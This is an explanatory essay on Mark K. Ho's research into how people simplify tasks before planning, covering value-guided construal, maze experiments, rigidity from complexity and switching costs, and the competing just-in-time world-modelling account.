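# Mark K. Ho on simplification and rigidity in human planning

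## How people simplify a task before they plan

Mark K. Ho is a cognitive scientist at New York University, where he leads the Computation and Decision-Making Lab. He studies how people with limited attention and memory make good plans when the world contains far more detail than they can think about.

Planning, in cognitive science and computer science alike, means working out in advance what to do and in which circumstances. Researchers usually describe a task by the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them, the chance that an action in one situation leads to another, and the reward for each step. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. In a maze the situations are the squares of the grid and the actions are the four directions. If every move costs one point, the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal from wherever the person happens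 to stand. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a paper from Ho's group, write the value of a policy π in a situation s as

V(s, π) = Σ_a π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, π)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a person following the policy takes action a in situation s, R(s, a) is the reward for doing so, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. A perfect planner finds the policy with the highest value in every situation.

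For most real tasks, nobody can do this. Someone who looks 20 moves ahead, with four choices at each move, faces about a trillion sequences. Cleverer methods avoid listing every sequence, but the number of possible situations also grows very quickly. Ten cars that could each be in any of 20 places can be arranged in some ten trillion ways. Computer scientists call this the curse of dimensionality. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of a jet-lagged visitor who looks at a map of the London Underground and wants to get to Buckingham Palace.

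The classic answer, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked out for problems such as chess, is to search selectively. The player keeps the whole board, the pieces and the rules in mind but examines only the sequences of moves that look promising. Later psychologists studied similar shortcuts, such as looking only a few moves ahead. These strategies all leave the task representation unchanged. This is the mental picture of the task's objects, actions and consequences that a person uses to plan. Ho and his co-authors start from the observation that people can change this picture too. For example, a chess player who thinks only about three pieces in one corner has made the problem smaller before considering any moves.

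Resource rationality, the view that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention, offers a way to work out which details the player should keep. In the textbook picture of rational choice, only rewards count, but a resource-rational planner also considers the effort of thinking, and so may do well to settle for a slightly worse plan that takes much less thought. Banerjee and colleagues value the approach because it lets researchers explain and predict people's departures from ideal rationality, which they previously mostly described. The danger is that a theorist who can choose the measure of mental effort afterwards can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Ho's main theory, however, uses a very simple measure, and he and his colleagues registered its predictions before they collected their data.

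### Value-guided construal

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified task representation a construal: it keeps some details of the task and leaves out the rest. According to their theory, value-guided construal, people pick the construal with the best balance of usefulness and simplicity. Ho, in *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, a lecture, writes the balance as

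V(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

The letter c stands for a construal, which is formally a set of cause-and-effect relationships, such as "if I walk into the couch, I stop", that the planner has picked out from all those in the task. π_c is the policy that would be best if the task contained only those relationships. U(π_c), the behavioural utility of the construal, is how well that policy does in the real task. C(c), the complexity cost, is the mental effort of holding more details in the construal, which Ho and colleagues measure by counting the details. V(c), the value of the construal, is U(π_c) minus C(c).

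The formula has two nested steps. In the outer step, the planner chooses a construal, and in the inner step, works out the best policy within it. The outer choice depends on the inner result because a construal's value depends on the plan it produces.

Ho and colleagues score a plan in the real task, not in the simplified one that produced it. They imagine someone rearranging a living room who keeps in mind that the coffee table will move when pulled but leaves out the couch. The plan works in the imagined room, but when the person follows it in the actual room, they back into the couch and stumble, which counts toward U.

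An example with invented numbers shows why people must simplify. A maze has three obstacles, A, B and C, and only A affects the best route. Each move subtracts one point. A person who plans without A walks into it and wastes moves, so the plan scores −20 in the real maze, whereas a plan that takes A into account scores −12. Each obstacle included in the construal also subtracts one point for mental effort.

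| Obstacles in the construal | Behavioural utility U(π_c) | Complexity cost C(c) | Value V(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| A | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| A and B | −12 | 2 | −14 |
| A, B and C | −12 | 3 | −15 |

The best construal contains only A. Leaving out A lowers the score by seven points, while including B lowers it by one. Suppose the planner instead scored each construal by the route through the imagined maze. Without A, there would seem to be a short cut through the place where A stands, and the trip might look ten moves long. The empty construal would then score −10 and beat all the others. Removing an obstacle can never make an imagined route longer, so a planner who trusted the imagined score would leave out every obstacle in every maze.

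Value-guided construal does not always favour keeping what is relevant. If holding each obstacle in mind subtracted nine points, the construal with A would be worth −21, and the planner would do better to ignore A and accept the bump.

Ho and colleagues allow for some noise in how people choose a construal. The probability of a construal rises exponentially with its value. At the setting they preregistered, a construal worth one point more than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so people are predicted to choose the best one almost always. For each obstacle, they then add up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. The total predicts how likely a person is to have that obstacle in mind, and experiments can test this prediction.

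The procedure for finding the best construal is odd because it takes much more work than solving the full maze once. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and Ho and colleagues had a computer plan with every one and then test each plan in the full maze. They reply that the calculation is a standard to compare people against, not a description of how people think. In his lecture, Ho adds that a search that builds up from the empty construal could efficiently come close to the best one. The formula also treats each task as new, so it cannot account for functional fixedness, in which someone focused on an object's usual use overlooks a useful but unfamiliar one.

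A construal that includes only obstacle A is a false description of the maze, which has two more obstacles. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives an everyday example of a harmless falsehood, in which someone is driving to a new destination in a familiar town. The driver may know every bike path there but is unlikely to include them in the model of the town used for this trip, since cars cannot use them and the route will be the same either way. In Abel and Ho's terms, the simpler model preserves the value relations of the fuller one, so a plan that is better than another in the detailed town is still better in the town without bike paths. Whether a construal is good therefore depends on its purpose rather than its resemblance to the town, and the same omission could spoil the plan if the driver switched to a bicycle.

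### The maze experiments

To test whether people simplify in this way, Ho and colleagues had participants steer a blue dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had a cross of black walls in the middle, while the start, the goal and the blue obstacles changed from trial to trial. Participants could see everything in the maze, so they only had to choose what to take into account.

In the first study, 161 participants each worked through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, they saw it again with one obstacle highlighted at a time and rated, on an eight-point scale, how aware of that obstacle they had been at any point. The ratings fit the theory. Converted to a 0-to-1 scale, they rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in an obstacle's predicted probability. The pattern held in a second study, where the obstacles vanished after the first move and participants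 had to plan the whole route beforehand.

Awareness ratings are limited evidence because they ask people to judge their own past attention, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. Participants saw one green and one yellow obstacle, chose which had been in the maze, and rated their confidence. The test used four new mazes with "critical" obstacles, which affect the choice of route but lie far from it. In a lecture, Ho illustrates this with a truck blocking a distant bridge. A driver who sees the truck early takes another road because of it and never comes near it. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember critical obstacles, whereas if they remembered only what they passed, they would forget these obstacles as they do irrelevant ones. Among the 78 participants who took the recall test, the theory's predictions correlated with both accuracy and confidence, and an obstacle one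 standard deviation higher in predicted probability had nearly double the odds of correct recall.

Some obstacles may be easier to remember for reasons unrelated to planning, so Ho and colleagues ran two control groups. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a path that an earlier participant had taken, and so made the same moves without having to work them out. Both groups then answered the same probes. After controlling for these answers, Ho and colleagues found that the theory still helped explain what the planners remembered. Its effect on recall accuracy fell only slightly (the coefficient went from 0.65 to 0.58), but its effects on confidence and awareness fell by more than half. Much of what people feel they noticed in a maze apparently comes from looking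 at it and moving through it, so recall accuracy is the better evidence that people form a construal in order to plan.

In the last two studies, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, which made some of the planning observable. People were more likely to uncover the obstacles that are worth keeping according to the theory, and they kept the mouse on them longer. These results support the broad idea that people plan over a selective picture of the task. It is less clear whether they select by Ho's formula. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) presents a rival model that fits the mouse data more closely, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues find that an obstacle's neighbours also affect whether people notice it.

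### Postponing details and setting subgoals

A planner can save effort by putting off a detail as well as by leaving it out for good. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, describe someone packing for a flight that leaves in three hours. The traveller plans how to finish packing and get a car to the airport, but leaves the way from security to the gate for later, even though missing the flight would make the packing pointless. The researchers treat this as planning one's planning. They measure the effort a partial plan takes by how far its choices depart from choosing at random, summed over all the situations the planner imagines. Their ideal planner weighs this effort against reward, taking into account that it can plan more later. In the first experiment, with 50 recruits, participants took longer over their first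 move in mazes where the ideal partial plan took more effort by this measure. The measure predicted their hesitation better than seven others, including route length, but alone it accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation between mazes. The second experiment, with 60 recruits, moved the participant's dot to a random place in mid-maze on half the rounds. People reacted more slowly when the new position called for a plan more unlike the old one. That result is shakier, because the effect shrank a good deal when the researchers took account of how far the dot had jumped, which was the stronger predictor.

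A planner can also keep the whole task and cut it into pieces. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, give the example of a person at work who is unsure of the way to the post office and heads first for a familiar café from which the rest is easy. Their model has three nested levels: choosing a set of useful subgoals for the area, choosing which of these to visit on a given trip, and finding the steps to each. A good subgoal keeps the route short and reduces the search needed to find it. In one simulated grid, a search that spread outward evenly from the start examined 49 squares when it aimed straight for the goal and 26 when it went by way of the best subgoal. The benefit depends on how one searches, and a subgoal can leave a planner who wanders at random worse off. The model reproduced three of four earlier findings by other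 researchers on where people divide up a task. The journal version, *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023), reports a larger test in which 806 participants learned to find their way around one of 30 small networks and then named the subgoals they would use. Among theories that derive subgoals from the purpose of decomposing a task, the best fit came from a version of the model in which the search looks a little further ahead on each pass. A simple rule of thumb, picking the place that lies on the most shortest routes, fitted the answers even better. Since the rule and the model mostly recommend the same places, Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like the rule to approximate the full calculation with less computation. But even the rule, taken literally, requires the shortest route between every pair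 of places, which their participants are unlikely to have worked out.

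## Why people keep a simplification that no longer serves them

People often fail to take in a detail when it becomes useful, as they would if they chose a construal afresh for every task, which value-guided construal assumes they do. The psychologist Karl Duncker showed this in the 1940s when he gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People often miss this because they see the box only as a container for the tacks.

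Ho discusses the candle problem in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). The people who fail are thinking, since they try to melt the candle onto the wall or tack it there directly. They also know that a tack can hold a box to a wall, and when they hear the solution they agree that they should have found it. But they don't use what they know about boxes when they plan. In his lecture, Ho describes this as using the wrong task representation, because people construe the box as a container when they need to construe it as a support.

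Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, attribute such functional fixedness to the avoidance of two mental costs. The complexity cost was already part of the earlier theory. The switching cost is the effort of changing from one kind of construal to another. Ho gives the example of a pedestrian who comes upon a building and can think of it as one large obstacle or as a network of rooms and hallways that might offer a way through. The first view is crude, but it saves effort at almost no loss because people seldom take a route through a stranger's home. Someone used to thinking of buildings this way will find it hard to see one differently, even when there is a way through. Ho compares the effort to that of switching between two languages.

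### Mazes with notches

The candle problem is a poor way to measure this mental effort, because a person can discover the solution only once. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths therefore designed a task in which the same choice comes up many times. Participants had to find a path through mazes made of blocks with notches in them. A participant could plan with a blocks-only construal, which treats every block as solid, or a blocks-and-notches construal, which includes the gaps. Each is a family of construals, since someone who ignores all the notches can still choose which blocks to think about.

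The task had 12 training mazes and 8 test mazes. Ho says the notches in the blocks were of little use at first, so people could safely ignore them, but they offered shortcuts in later mazes. Participants could take any path they liked. Someone who kept treating the blocks as solid could still reach the goal by a longer route, and an observer might mistake the detour for a preference.

The researchers preregistered two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults. People tended to ignore the notches while they were useless, and many kept ignoring them when a notch would have helped. For the first study, Ho's lecture gives a coefficient of −1.90 for the training condition (standard error 0.17), so training clearly made a difference. Behaviour also shifted from maze to maze (0.11 per trial, standard error 0.02). There is weaker evidence that this shift depended on training (interaction 0.09, standard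 error 0.04). The training effect matters for the theory because a planner without a memory would treat a test maze the same way whatever had come before it.

To explain the behaviour, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths built a computational model of a person going through the whole series of mazes. Nobody can observe a construal directly, so they modelled it as a hidden strategy. The simulated person starts with one of the two strategies, uses it to plan a route, and follows that route. At the next maze, the person either keeps the strategy or changes it, then plans and moves again. The researchers can then infer which strategies people most likely used from their routes and reaction times.

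The idea can be sketched by adding one term to the earlier formula:

V_t(k) = U_t(k) − C(k) − S(k, k_{t−1})

The strategy the person considers for maze t is k, and the one they used in the previous maze is k_{t−1}. As before, U is behavioural utility and C is complexity cost, which is higher when the strategy includes the notches. S is the switching cost, which is zero if the strategy stays the same.

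Neither cost alone would explain the whole pattern. With only a complexity cost, people would ignore the notches in training, where they are useless, but would start using them in the first maze where the shortcut was worth the effort. With only a switching cost, people would tend to keep whatever strategy they had, but would have no reason to prefer the blocks-only strategy in training, where both strategies lead to the same route. With both costs, people first settle on the simpler strategy and then keep it too long. Ho reports that combining the two costs explained behaviour best. According to the published paper, the model accounted for participants' good plans, poor plans and reaction times.

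### When it is rational to stay put

Whether keeping an old construal is a mistake depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut saves 4 steps in each test maze, that keeping the notches in mind takes as much effort as 2 steps per maze, and that switching takes as much effort as 5 steps, once. Switching is then worthwhile only over three or more mazes.

| Mazes still to come | Steps saved | Cost of noticing notches | Cost of switching | Net gain |
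|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Switching loses 3 on a single maze but gains 11 over all eight. A person who considers only the current maze will see a loss of 3 each time, so they will reasonably stay put on all eight and end up 11 worse off than someone who switched at the start.

Even a person who looks ahead may have good reason to keep the simplification, because they do not know what the later mazes contain. If only five of the eight had a usable shortcut, switching at the start would save 20 steps but add 21. Switching is worthwhile only if at least six do, and after a dozen mazes in which the notches led nowhere, few people would expect that many. Their persistence may have been sensible given the evidence they had, even though it looks foolish in hindsight.

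The word "rational" in the paper's title could therefore mean different things, depending on whether the simulated planner takes future mazes into account. A later formula from Ho's group suggests that the planner does not. Banerjee and colleagues, citing the 2023 paper, make the probability of a construal rise with its value in the present situation plus a bias, which may come from experience with similar tasks. In their example, a driver from North Dakota has learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. The formula has no term for a construal's benefit in later tasks. If the notch model works the same way, its planner strikes a reasonable balance in each maze but can still do badly over the series.

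Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, does count future tasks. The paper is a theory of why mathematicians invent new concepts, illustrated with historical cases, and it gives a condition for when a change of representation is worthwhile:

E[C_discover + C_new] < E[C_old]

C_discover is the effort needed to find the new representation, C_new is the effort needed to solve the problem with it, and C_old is the effort needed to carry on with the old one. E is the expected value, used because nobody knows these amounts in advance. Finding a new representation can also prove worthwhile later, if it makes other problems easier. John Napier, for example, complained that long multiplications and divisions were tedious. His logarithms replaced them with additions and subtractions, for every later calculation as well as the one at hand.

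Aenugu also suggests that people can tell it is time to look for a new representation when they keep working but make less and less progress, and become bored or frustrated. In Duncker's problem, a person who keeps trying to stick the candle to the wall gets nowhere and so has reason to think again, but a person who walks around a notched block in the mazes reaches the goal as usual and gets no sign that there was a shorter way.

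The candle problem is hard to explain by a switching cost. Seeing the box as a shelf takes little effort once someone has pointed it out, and the old construal never solves the problem, so a planner who knew the value of both construals would switch unless the switching cost were enormous. More plausibly, people do not know that the other construal is worth having. To find out what a notch or an empty box is good for, they would have to include it in a plan, and their present construal keeps them from doing that. In Aenugu's terms, most of the switching cost lies in discovery.

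### Seeing a better way and not taking it

A person may keep using an old method because they have not noticed a better one, or because they have noticed it but do not use it. A missed shortcut looks the same in both cases. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these cases in research on "cognitive set", the tendency of a familiar strategy to keep people from using better ones. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022) review this research and add their own experiment in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*.

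In Abraham Luchins's classic water-jar problems of 1942, thousands of people of different ages and backgrounds learned a four-step method and kept using it where one step would have done. When Luchins showed them the short method, some protested that he had not taught it to them. Their protest sounds more like a belief about what the task allowed than a failure to see the alternative. A later study of chess players suggests that people do fail to see alternatives. Experts who knew a familiar checkmate pattern said they were looking for something better, but they kept looking mainly at the pieces in that pattern.

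Pope-Caldwell and Washburn made the better option easy to see. Their participants, 67 American undergraduates, learned to click on two squares in order and then on a triangle. In half of the later trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and clicking on it straight away counted as correct. Only seven people used this shortcut in more than half of the trials that offered it. Yet the participants who kept to the long sequence probably saw the triangle, because they looked at its location more often when it was there. In a questionnaire, 29 of the 60 people who rarely took the shortcut showed that they had noticed the triangle appearing early.

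The researchers then showed about half of the participants a video of the shortcut and the rest a video of the familiar sequence. Afterwards, 24 of the 34 people who had seen the shortcut used it most of the time, compared with 3 of the 33 in the other group. This suggests that most people had held back mainly because of the effort or risk of finding out whether the shortcut worked. The other ten who had seen it almost never used it, which is harder to explain. They may have found it tiresome to switch, but Pope-Caldwell and Washburn admit that some people may have thought they were not supposed to take the shortcut.

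Eye movements are also imperfect evidence, since people may look at a triangle because it stands out or because they expect to click on it later. And a person can look straight at something without considering what it could do. Duncker's participants could all see the box, and someone in the notch mazes may see a gap in a block and still plan as if the block were solid. The theory of Ho, Cohen and Griffiths concerns what people include in their plans, which can differ from what they see.

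### Does a switching cost explain rigidity?

A switching cost can explain why people keep an old construal only if it also predicts something else. If researchers infer the cost only from the fact that people keep the construal, it may just be another name for rigidity.

Reaction times can show differences in planning that routes do not. In a maze with useless notches, a person who considers the notches will take the same path as a person who ignores them, but should be slower to plan because they have more to think about. Ho reports that complexity costs predicted reaction times. This makes it more likely that the costs in the model correspond to real mental work, at least for complexity. The most direct sign of a switching cost would be a delay that appears in the maze where a person changes construal and disappears once they have settled into the new one.

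Pope-Caldwell and Washburn looked for such a delay in their own task. People seemed to respond slightly more slowly when they switched between the long sequence and the shortcut than when they repeated the one they had just used. But the estimate was also consistent with no delay, and the two researchers advise caution. The analysis also covered only people who used the shortcut most of the time, so it cannot show what kept the others from trying it.

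Reaction times do not always rise with the amount of detail, either. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, had 70 people work out how the temperature, colour and weight of flasks in an alchemy game affected one another. At every step, participants chose between coarse, medium and fine readings. Median reaction times were 7.6 seconds for coarse and medium readings and 7.3 seconds for fine ones. Participants also moved away from the simplest option, with coarse readings falling from 25 to 17 per cent of choices between the first task and the last. Medium readings, which were detailed enough for the goals without being too noisy, rose from 35 to 46 per cent. The task is quite different from a maze, and choosing a reading is not the same as holding details in mind while planning. But it may matter that the game repeatedly asked people to choose a level of detail,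 whereas nobody reminds participants in a notch maze that they have a choice.

People also persist in much simpler tasks, where the term "construal" fits less naturally. In the experiments of *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature of a dynamic decision-making system*, participants moved around an obstacle to reach a target. When the obstacle shifted gradually in one direction from trial to trial, people tended to keep passing it on the same side as before. They also reacted faster than when it jumped at random. The title states the rival explanation, that persistence emerges from the way decisions unfold over time. If so, people can behave as though there were a switching cost without weighing one. Reaction times alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the same data can be described as slower responses after a switch or faster responses after a repeat.

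Another possibility is that people save effort by reusing a plan. *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?* reports that people who open a column of drawers from top to bottom begin with the palm turned down, and keep the hand closer to that position than when they start from the bottom. On one account, adjusting the last movement plan takes less effort than making a new one. The same may be true of construals. The effort would then lie in building the new construal, and should shrink if the person has used it before. Any difficulty in letting go of the old construal would remain, so an experiment could separate the two by first giving people practice with both construals.

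*Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* reports the finding that is hardest to explain by a simple switching cost. Chimpanzees that had used a tool to solve one problem were then less efficient than a control group at a second problem, which required the same tool for a different function. The effect was still there nine months later, long after any difficulty in changing from a recent activity should have worn off. The chimpanzees seem to have remembered what the tool was for, and they showed the same fixation when they had only watched another chimpanzee use it. Such a lasting association fits the learned bias in Banerjee and colleagues' formula better than a switching cost between one maze and the next. Human fixedness may well involve both, since someone who has just solved 12 mazes has a recent habit, while Duncker's participants had known boxes as containers all their lives.

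### Getting unstuck

In the SPSP article, Ho recommends staying open to different ways of simplifying a situation, which follows from the theory. He adds that when a problem seems impossible to solve, trying to see it differently is often worth the effort. People can't stop simplifying and take in every detail, so someone stuck on the candle problem needs a different simplification, one in which the box is a support and the tacks it held no longer matter.

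This is most useful to people who know they are stuck. Someone whose old method still works has no reason to reconsider the problem, so a prompt from outside may help them more. Luchins found that people used the short method more often if he told them beforehand "Don't be blind", and Pope-Caldwell and Washburn cite a study in which Americans took the shortcut far more often after being told not to be afraid to try new things. These instructions made looking for a better method seem more worthwhile, or more permissible, without revealing what it was.

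## Whether people choose the best simplification

Value-guided construal assumes that a planner can tell a good construal from a bad one, but it is hard to see how. Banerjee and colleagues describe a driver who wants to overtake on a highway with two other cars in view, one in the passing lane and one parked at the roadside. A good construal includes the car in the passing lane and leaves out the parked one. But the driver apparently has to think about the parked car before knowing to leave it out.

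### The cost of choosing

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, by Tony Chen and colleagues at MIT, presents this puzzle as an objection. People simplify because planning with every detail takes too much effort. To choose the best construal, they need to know the value of each, which depends on how well its plan would do in the real task. To find that out, they have to test the plan against the full, detailed task. Choosing a construal would therefore take more work than planning with all the details.

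The calculation in the 2022 paper goes through every construal. Each additional obstacle doubles the number of construals, so a maze with 20 obstacles would have more than a million.

Ho and colleagues reply that the calculation is only a standard, and they leave how people find or learn a good construal to later research. Biologists likewise calculate where a bird should look for food without assuming that the bird does the sums. The reply is fair as far as the experiments go, since a standard can predict behaviour whatever produces it. But the explanation is incomplete, because the complexity cost includes the effort of holding details in mind and omits the effort of choosing them. If choosing took as much work as the objection implies, a person trying to save effort would do better not to simplify at all.

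The search Ho proposes in his lecture, which builds up from the empty construal, could reduce that work by examining the smaller construals first. With seven obstacles, only 29 of the 128 construals contain two or fewer, so the search would be short if the best construal is small. The planner could sometimes also tell when to stop. In the invented maze with obstacles A, B and C, the route looks ten moves long when the planner leaves out every obstacle, so no real plan can score above −10. A construal with three obstacles loses a point for each, so it cannot be worth more than −13, which is what the planner already gets with A alone.

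Experience could shorten the search further, since a driver who has overtaken hundreds of times may leave out parked cars from habit. But Banerjee and colleagues' formula adds this habitual bias to the value of each construal, so it doesn't reduce the calculation. Chen and colleagues also doubt that shortcuts learned in old tasks carry over easily to new ones.

A search through small construals still has to test each plan against the real maze, but this takes less work than the objection suggests. To test a plan, the planner only has to follow one route and see whether it hits an obstacle, rather than compare many routes to find the best one. A failed test also shows which obstacle the construal left out. A planner who added that obstacle and tried again would not need to compare construals at all, and Chen and colleagues build their own theory on this idea.

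### Is selective memory a by-product of planning?

In the lecture, Ho also considers whether the maze results could be a side effect of how people search for a route. A person might plan with the whole maze in mind but explore the most promising routes first. Their search would repeatedly run into some obstacles and never get near others, and they would later remember best the ones that had blocked them. Their memory of the maze would then be selective even though they hadn't simplified it.

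Ho and colleagues tested this with ten rival predictors of which obstacles people notice and remember. Two came from standard search algorithms. The researchers ran each one 200 times on every maze and counted how often it reached a square where an obstacle stood between it and the goal. The third was how close an obstacle lay to a bottleneck, a square that connects two otherwise separate regions of the maze. The fourth was how much the obstacle overlapped with the route a person would take if the maze had no obstacles. The other six were simpler measures, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the participant's own path.

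The researchers put these rival explanations into one statistical model with a version of value-guided construal that lets the planner revise the construal along the way. They then removed each predictor in turn and measured the change in the Akaike information criterion, which rises as the fit gets worse. For recall accuracy, removing value-guided construal raised it by 112. Removing distance from the participant's path, the next most important predictor, raised it by 6. Removing either search algorithm made no real difference, which suggests that these kinds of search don't explain what people remembered.

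The awareness ratings support the theory less well. In the first study, removing distance from the path raised the criterion by 1,080, compared with 499 for value-guided construal. This may be partly because people notice what they walk past. But in half the trials in the second study, participants gave their ratings after only two steps, and closeness to the best route still mattered slightly more (244 against 204). People seem to notice obstacles near the route they have in mind, beyond what the obstacles' usefulness for planning would explain.

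This comparison shows that an obstacle's usefulness, along with other influences, affects whether people notice it. That is weaker than Ho and colleagues' claim that people balance complexity and utility optimally, since a predictor can do better than ten others and still be wrong about many obstacles. The comparison also cannot rule out every kind of search, because a different search algorithm might encounter different obstacles.

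### Attention spreads to neighbouring obstacles

Any departures from the best construal may follow a pattern. To look for one, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed the awareness ratings from the first two maze studies. People were more aware of an obstacle when they were more aware of its two nearest neighbours (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29 in the first study), and less aware of it when they were more aware of the two obstacles farthest from it (−0.13 for both). The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the predictions of value-guided construal. Attention apparently works somewhat like a spotlight, in that it also takes in objects near its target.

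The researchers then ran a new experiment with 35 people and 24 mazes, each shown in four orientations. Participants had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the centre of the maze. Then the obstacles disappeared and participants steered from memory. Eye tracking showed that they kept their gaze on the centre in most trials, and the main results held when the researchers excluded the other trials.

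In half of the mazes, the useful obstacles were concentrated on the left or the right. People's ratings agreed better with value-guided construal in these one-sided mazes, perhaps because ignoring half of a maze is easier than picking out scattered obstacles. But in three of the twelve one-sided mazes, people on average paid more attention to the wrong side. Some participants favoured one side whatever the maze required. The strength of this preference in one-sided mazes correlated at 0.88 with its strength in the others.

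Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues built the spotlight into the theory by averaging value-guided construal's prediction for each obstacle with its predictions for any obstacles within three squares. The revised model therefore predicts that people will notice a useless obstacle more when it is near useful ones, and a useful obstacle less when it is near useless ones. It fitted the ratings better in all three datasets, although in the new experiment the improvement came only from mazes with useful obstacles on both sides.

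In the reviews that *eLife* published alongside da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' paper, one reviewer found it implausible that people would first form the best construal and only then blur it, as the revised model implies. The model therefore still has the problem that choosing a construal itself takes effort. The researchers left a fuller treatment for another project, but suggested that attention may narrow down the possible construals at the start. Another reviewer questioned the reliance on people's reports of what they were aware of, and found the task unlike real navigation. The researchers replied that awareness ratings in the 2022 data agreed closely with recall accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.86), and accepted that more natural tasks should come next. All three reviewers were content with the revision.

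The same reviewer asked whether noticing useless obstacles does any harm. Participants steered through the maze faster on trials where their ratings departed further from value-guided construal, which fits poorly with the theory. The researchers suggest that one-sided mazes may partly explain this, but people solved those mazes faster and gave ratings closer to the theory in them, which would tend to produce the opposite result. The mazes may have been too easy for a poor construal to matter, since people solved 95 per cent of them in under 20 seconds.

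### Adding details one at a time

In the just-in-time model of Chen and colleagues, the construal starts with almost nothing except the dot, the goal and the central cross. The simulated planner works out a route through this construal and begins to follow it in imagination. Before each step, it checks the next square against the real maze, which is still in view. If an obstacle is there, the planner adds it to the construal and works out a new route from its current position. It may also forget an obstacle that has not mattered for a while.

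In the maze with obstacles A, B and C, the planner would start to imagine a route through A, notice A, and look for a way around it. If the new route avoided B and C, the final construal would contain only A. This is the best construal under the value-guided construal formula, and the planner reaches it with two plans instead of making one for each of the eight possible construals.

Chen and colleagues compared their model with the best-fitting version of value-guided construal on all nine measures from the 2022 experiments. Theirs correlated better with people's responses on every one. Three of the results are:

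| Measure | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of obstacles, critical mazes (experiment 1C) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Obstacles uncovered with the mouse, original mazes (1D) | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Obstacles uncovered with the mouse, critical mazes (1E) | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The models make nearly the same predictions about recall (correlation 0.95). The mouse-tracking data separate them more clearly, but participants can't dismiss a hidden obstacle as irrelevant until they find out where it is. The set-up may therefore favour a theory of step-by-step discovery.

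The theories make different predictions in two kinds of case. In the first, two routes look equally good at the start, but a distant obstacle blocks one of them. Value-guided construal includes the obstacle, because a plan that ignored it might take the blocked route. A just-in-time planner includes it only if the imagined journey happens to go that way. In the second case, an object alters the journey but not its outcome, so value-guided construal leaves it out, while a just-in-time planner adds it when the imagined journey reaches it.

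To distinguish between the theories, Chen and colleagues asked 50 people to predict which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that did not affect which bucket it landed in, and had about an even chance of hitting others that would. People remembered the obstacles the ball was certain to hit better, as the just-in-time model predicts. That model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, whereas those of value-guided construal correlated at −0.65.

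This is the clearest evidence that people keep in mind what they encounter in imagination, whether or not it affects the result. It is less direct evidence against the original theory, because that theory is about planning, whereas predicting where a ball will land involves no choice of actions. Chen and colleagues therefore had to supply their own measure of a construal's usefulness, which was how closely a prediction made with it matched one made with every obstacle included.

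They also tested whether their method saves effort, using 40 randomly generated mazes and the score

V(A) = E[U(A)] − α C_computation(A) − β C_representation(A)

A is a planning method, and E[U(A)] is the average quality of its routes, where shorter routes are better. C_computation is the amount of searching, C_representation is the number of obstacles in the construal, and α and β set how much each counts. The score resembles the formula of value-guided construal with an added penalty for computation.

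The just-in-time model scored best for most values of α and β. Value-guided construal did better only when computation was not penalized and holding obstacles in mind was penalized lightly. Planning with the full maze was best when computation was penalized heavily and holding obstacles in mind was penalized lightly, presumably because a just-in-time planner has to plan again after each imagined collision.

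The just-in-time model also kept fewer obstacles on average. In one maze it kept about half of them, while value-guided construal kept them all. This is partly because of a technical detail in the simulations of value-guided construal, where a planner who has left out an obstacle may walk into it and keep pushing forever, which makes the plan worthless. A real person would stop and go around, so the calculation overstates how much people need to foresee.

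The efficiency result is also limited, because the simulated planner in that test headed greedily for the goal and never forgot anything. To match people's recall, Chen and colleagues gave it different settings, including some forgetting and a slight preference for exploring squares farther from the goal. The test therefore does not establish that people choose details efficiently. It does show that a planner can arrive at a small, useful construal without comparing many of them. The effort of choosing is therefore a reason to doubt that people find the best simplification, but not that they simplify at all, because a just-in-time planner settles for the details that matter on the route it happens to try.

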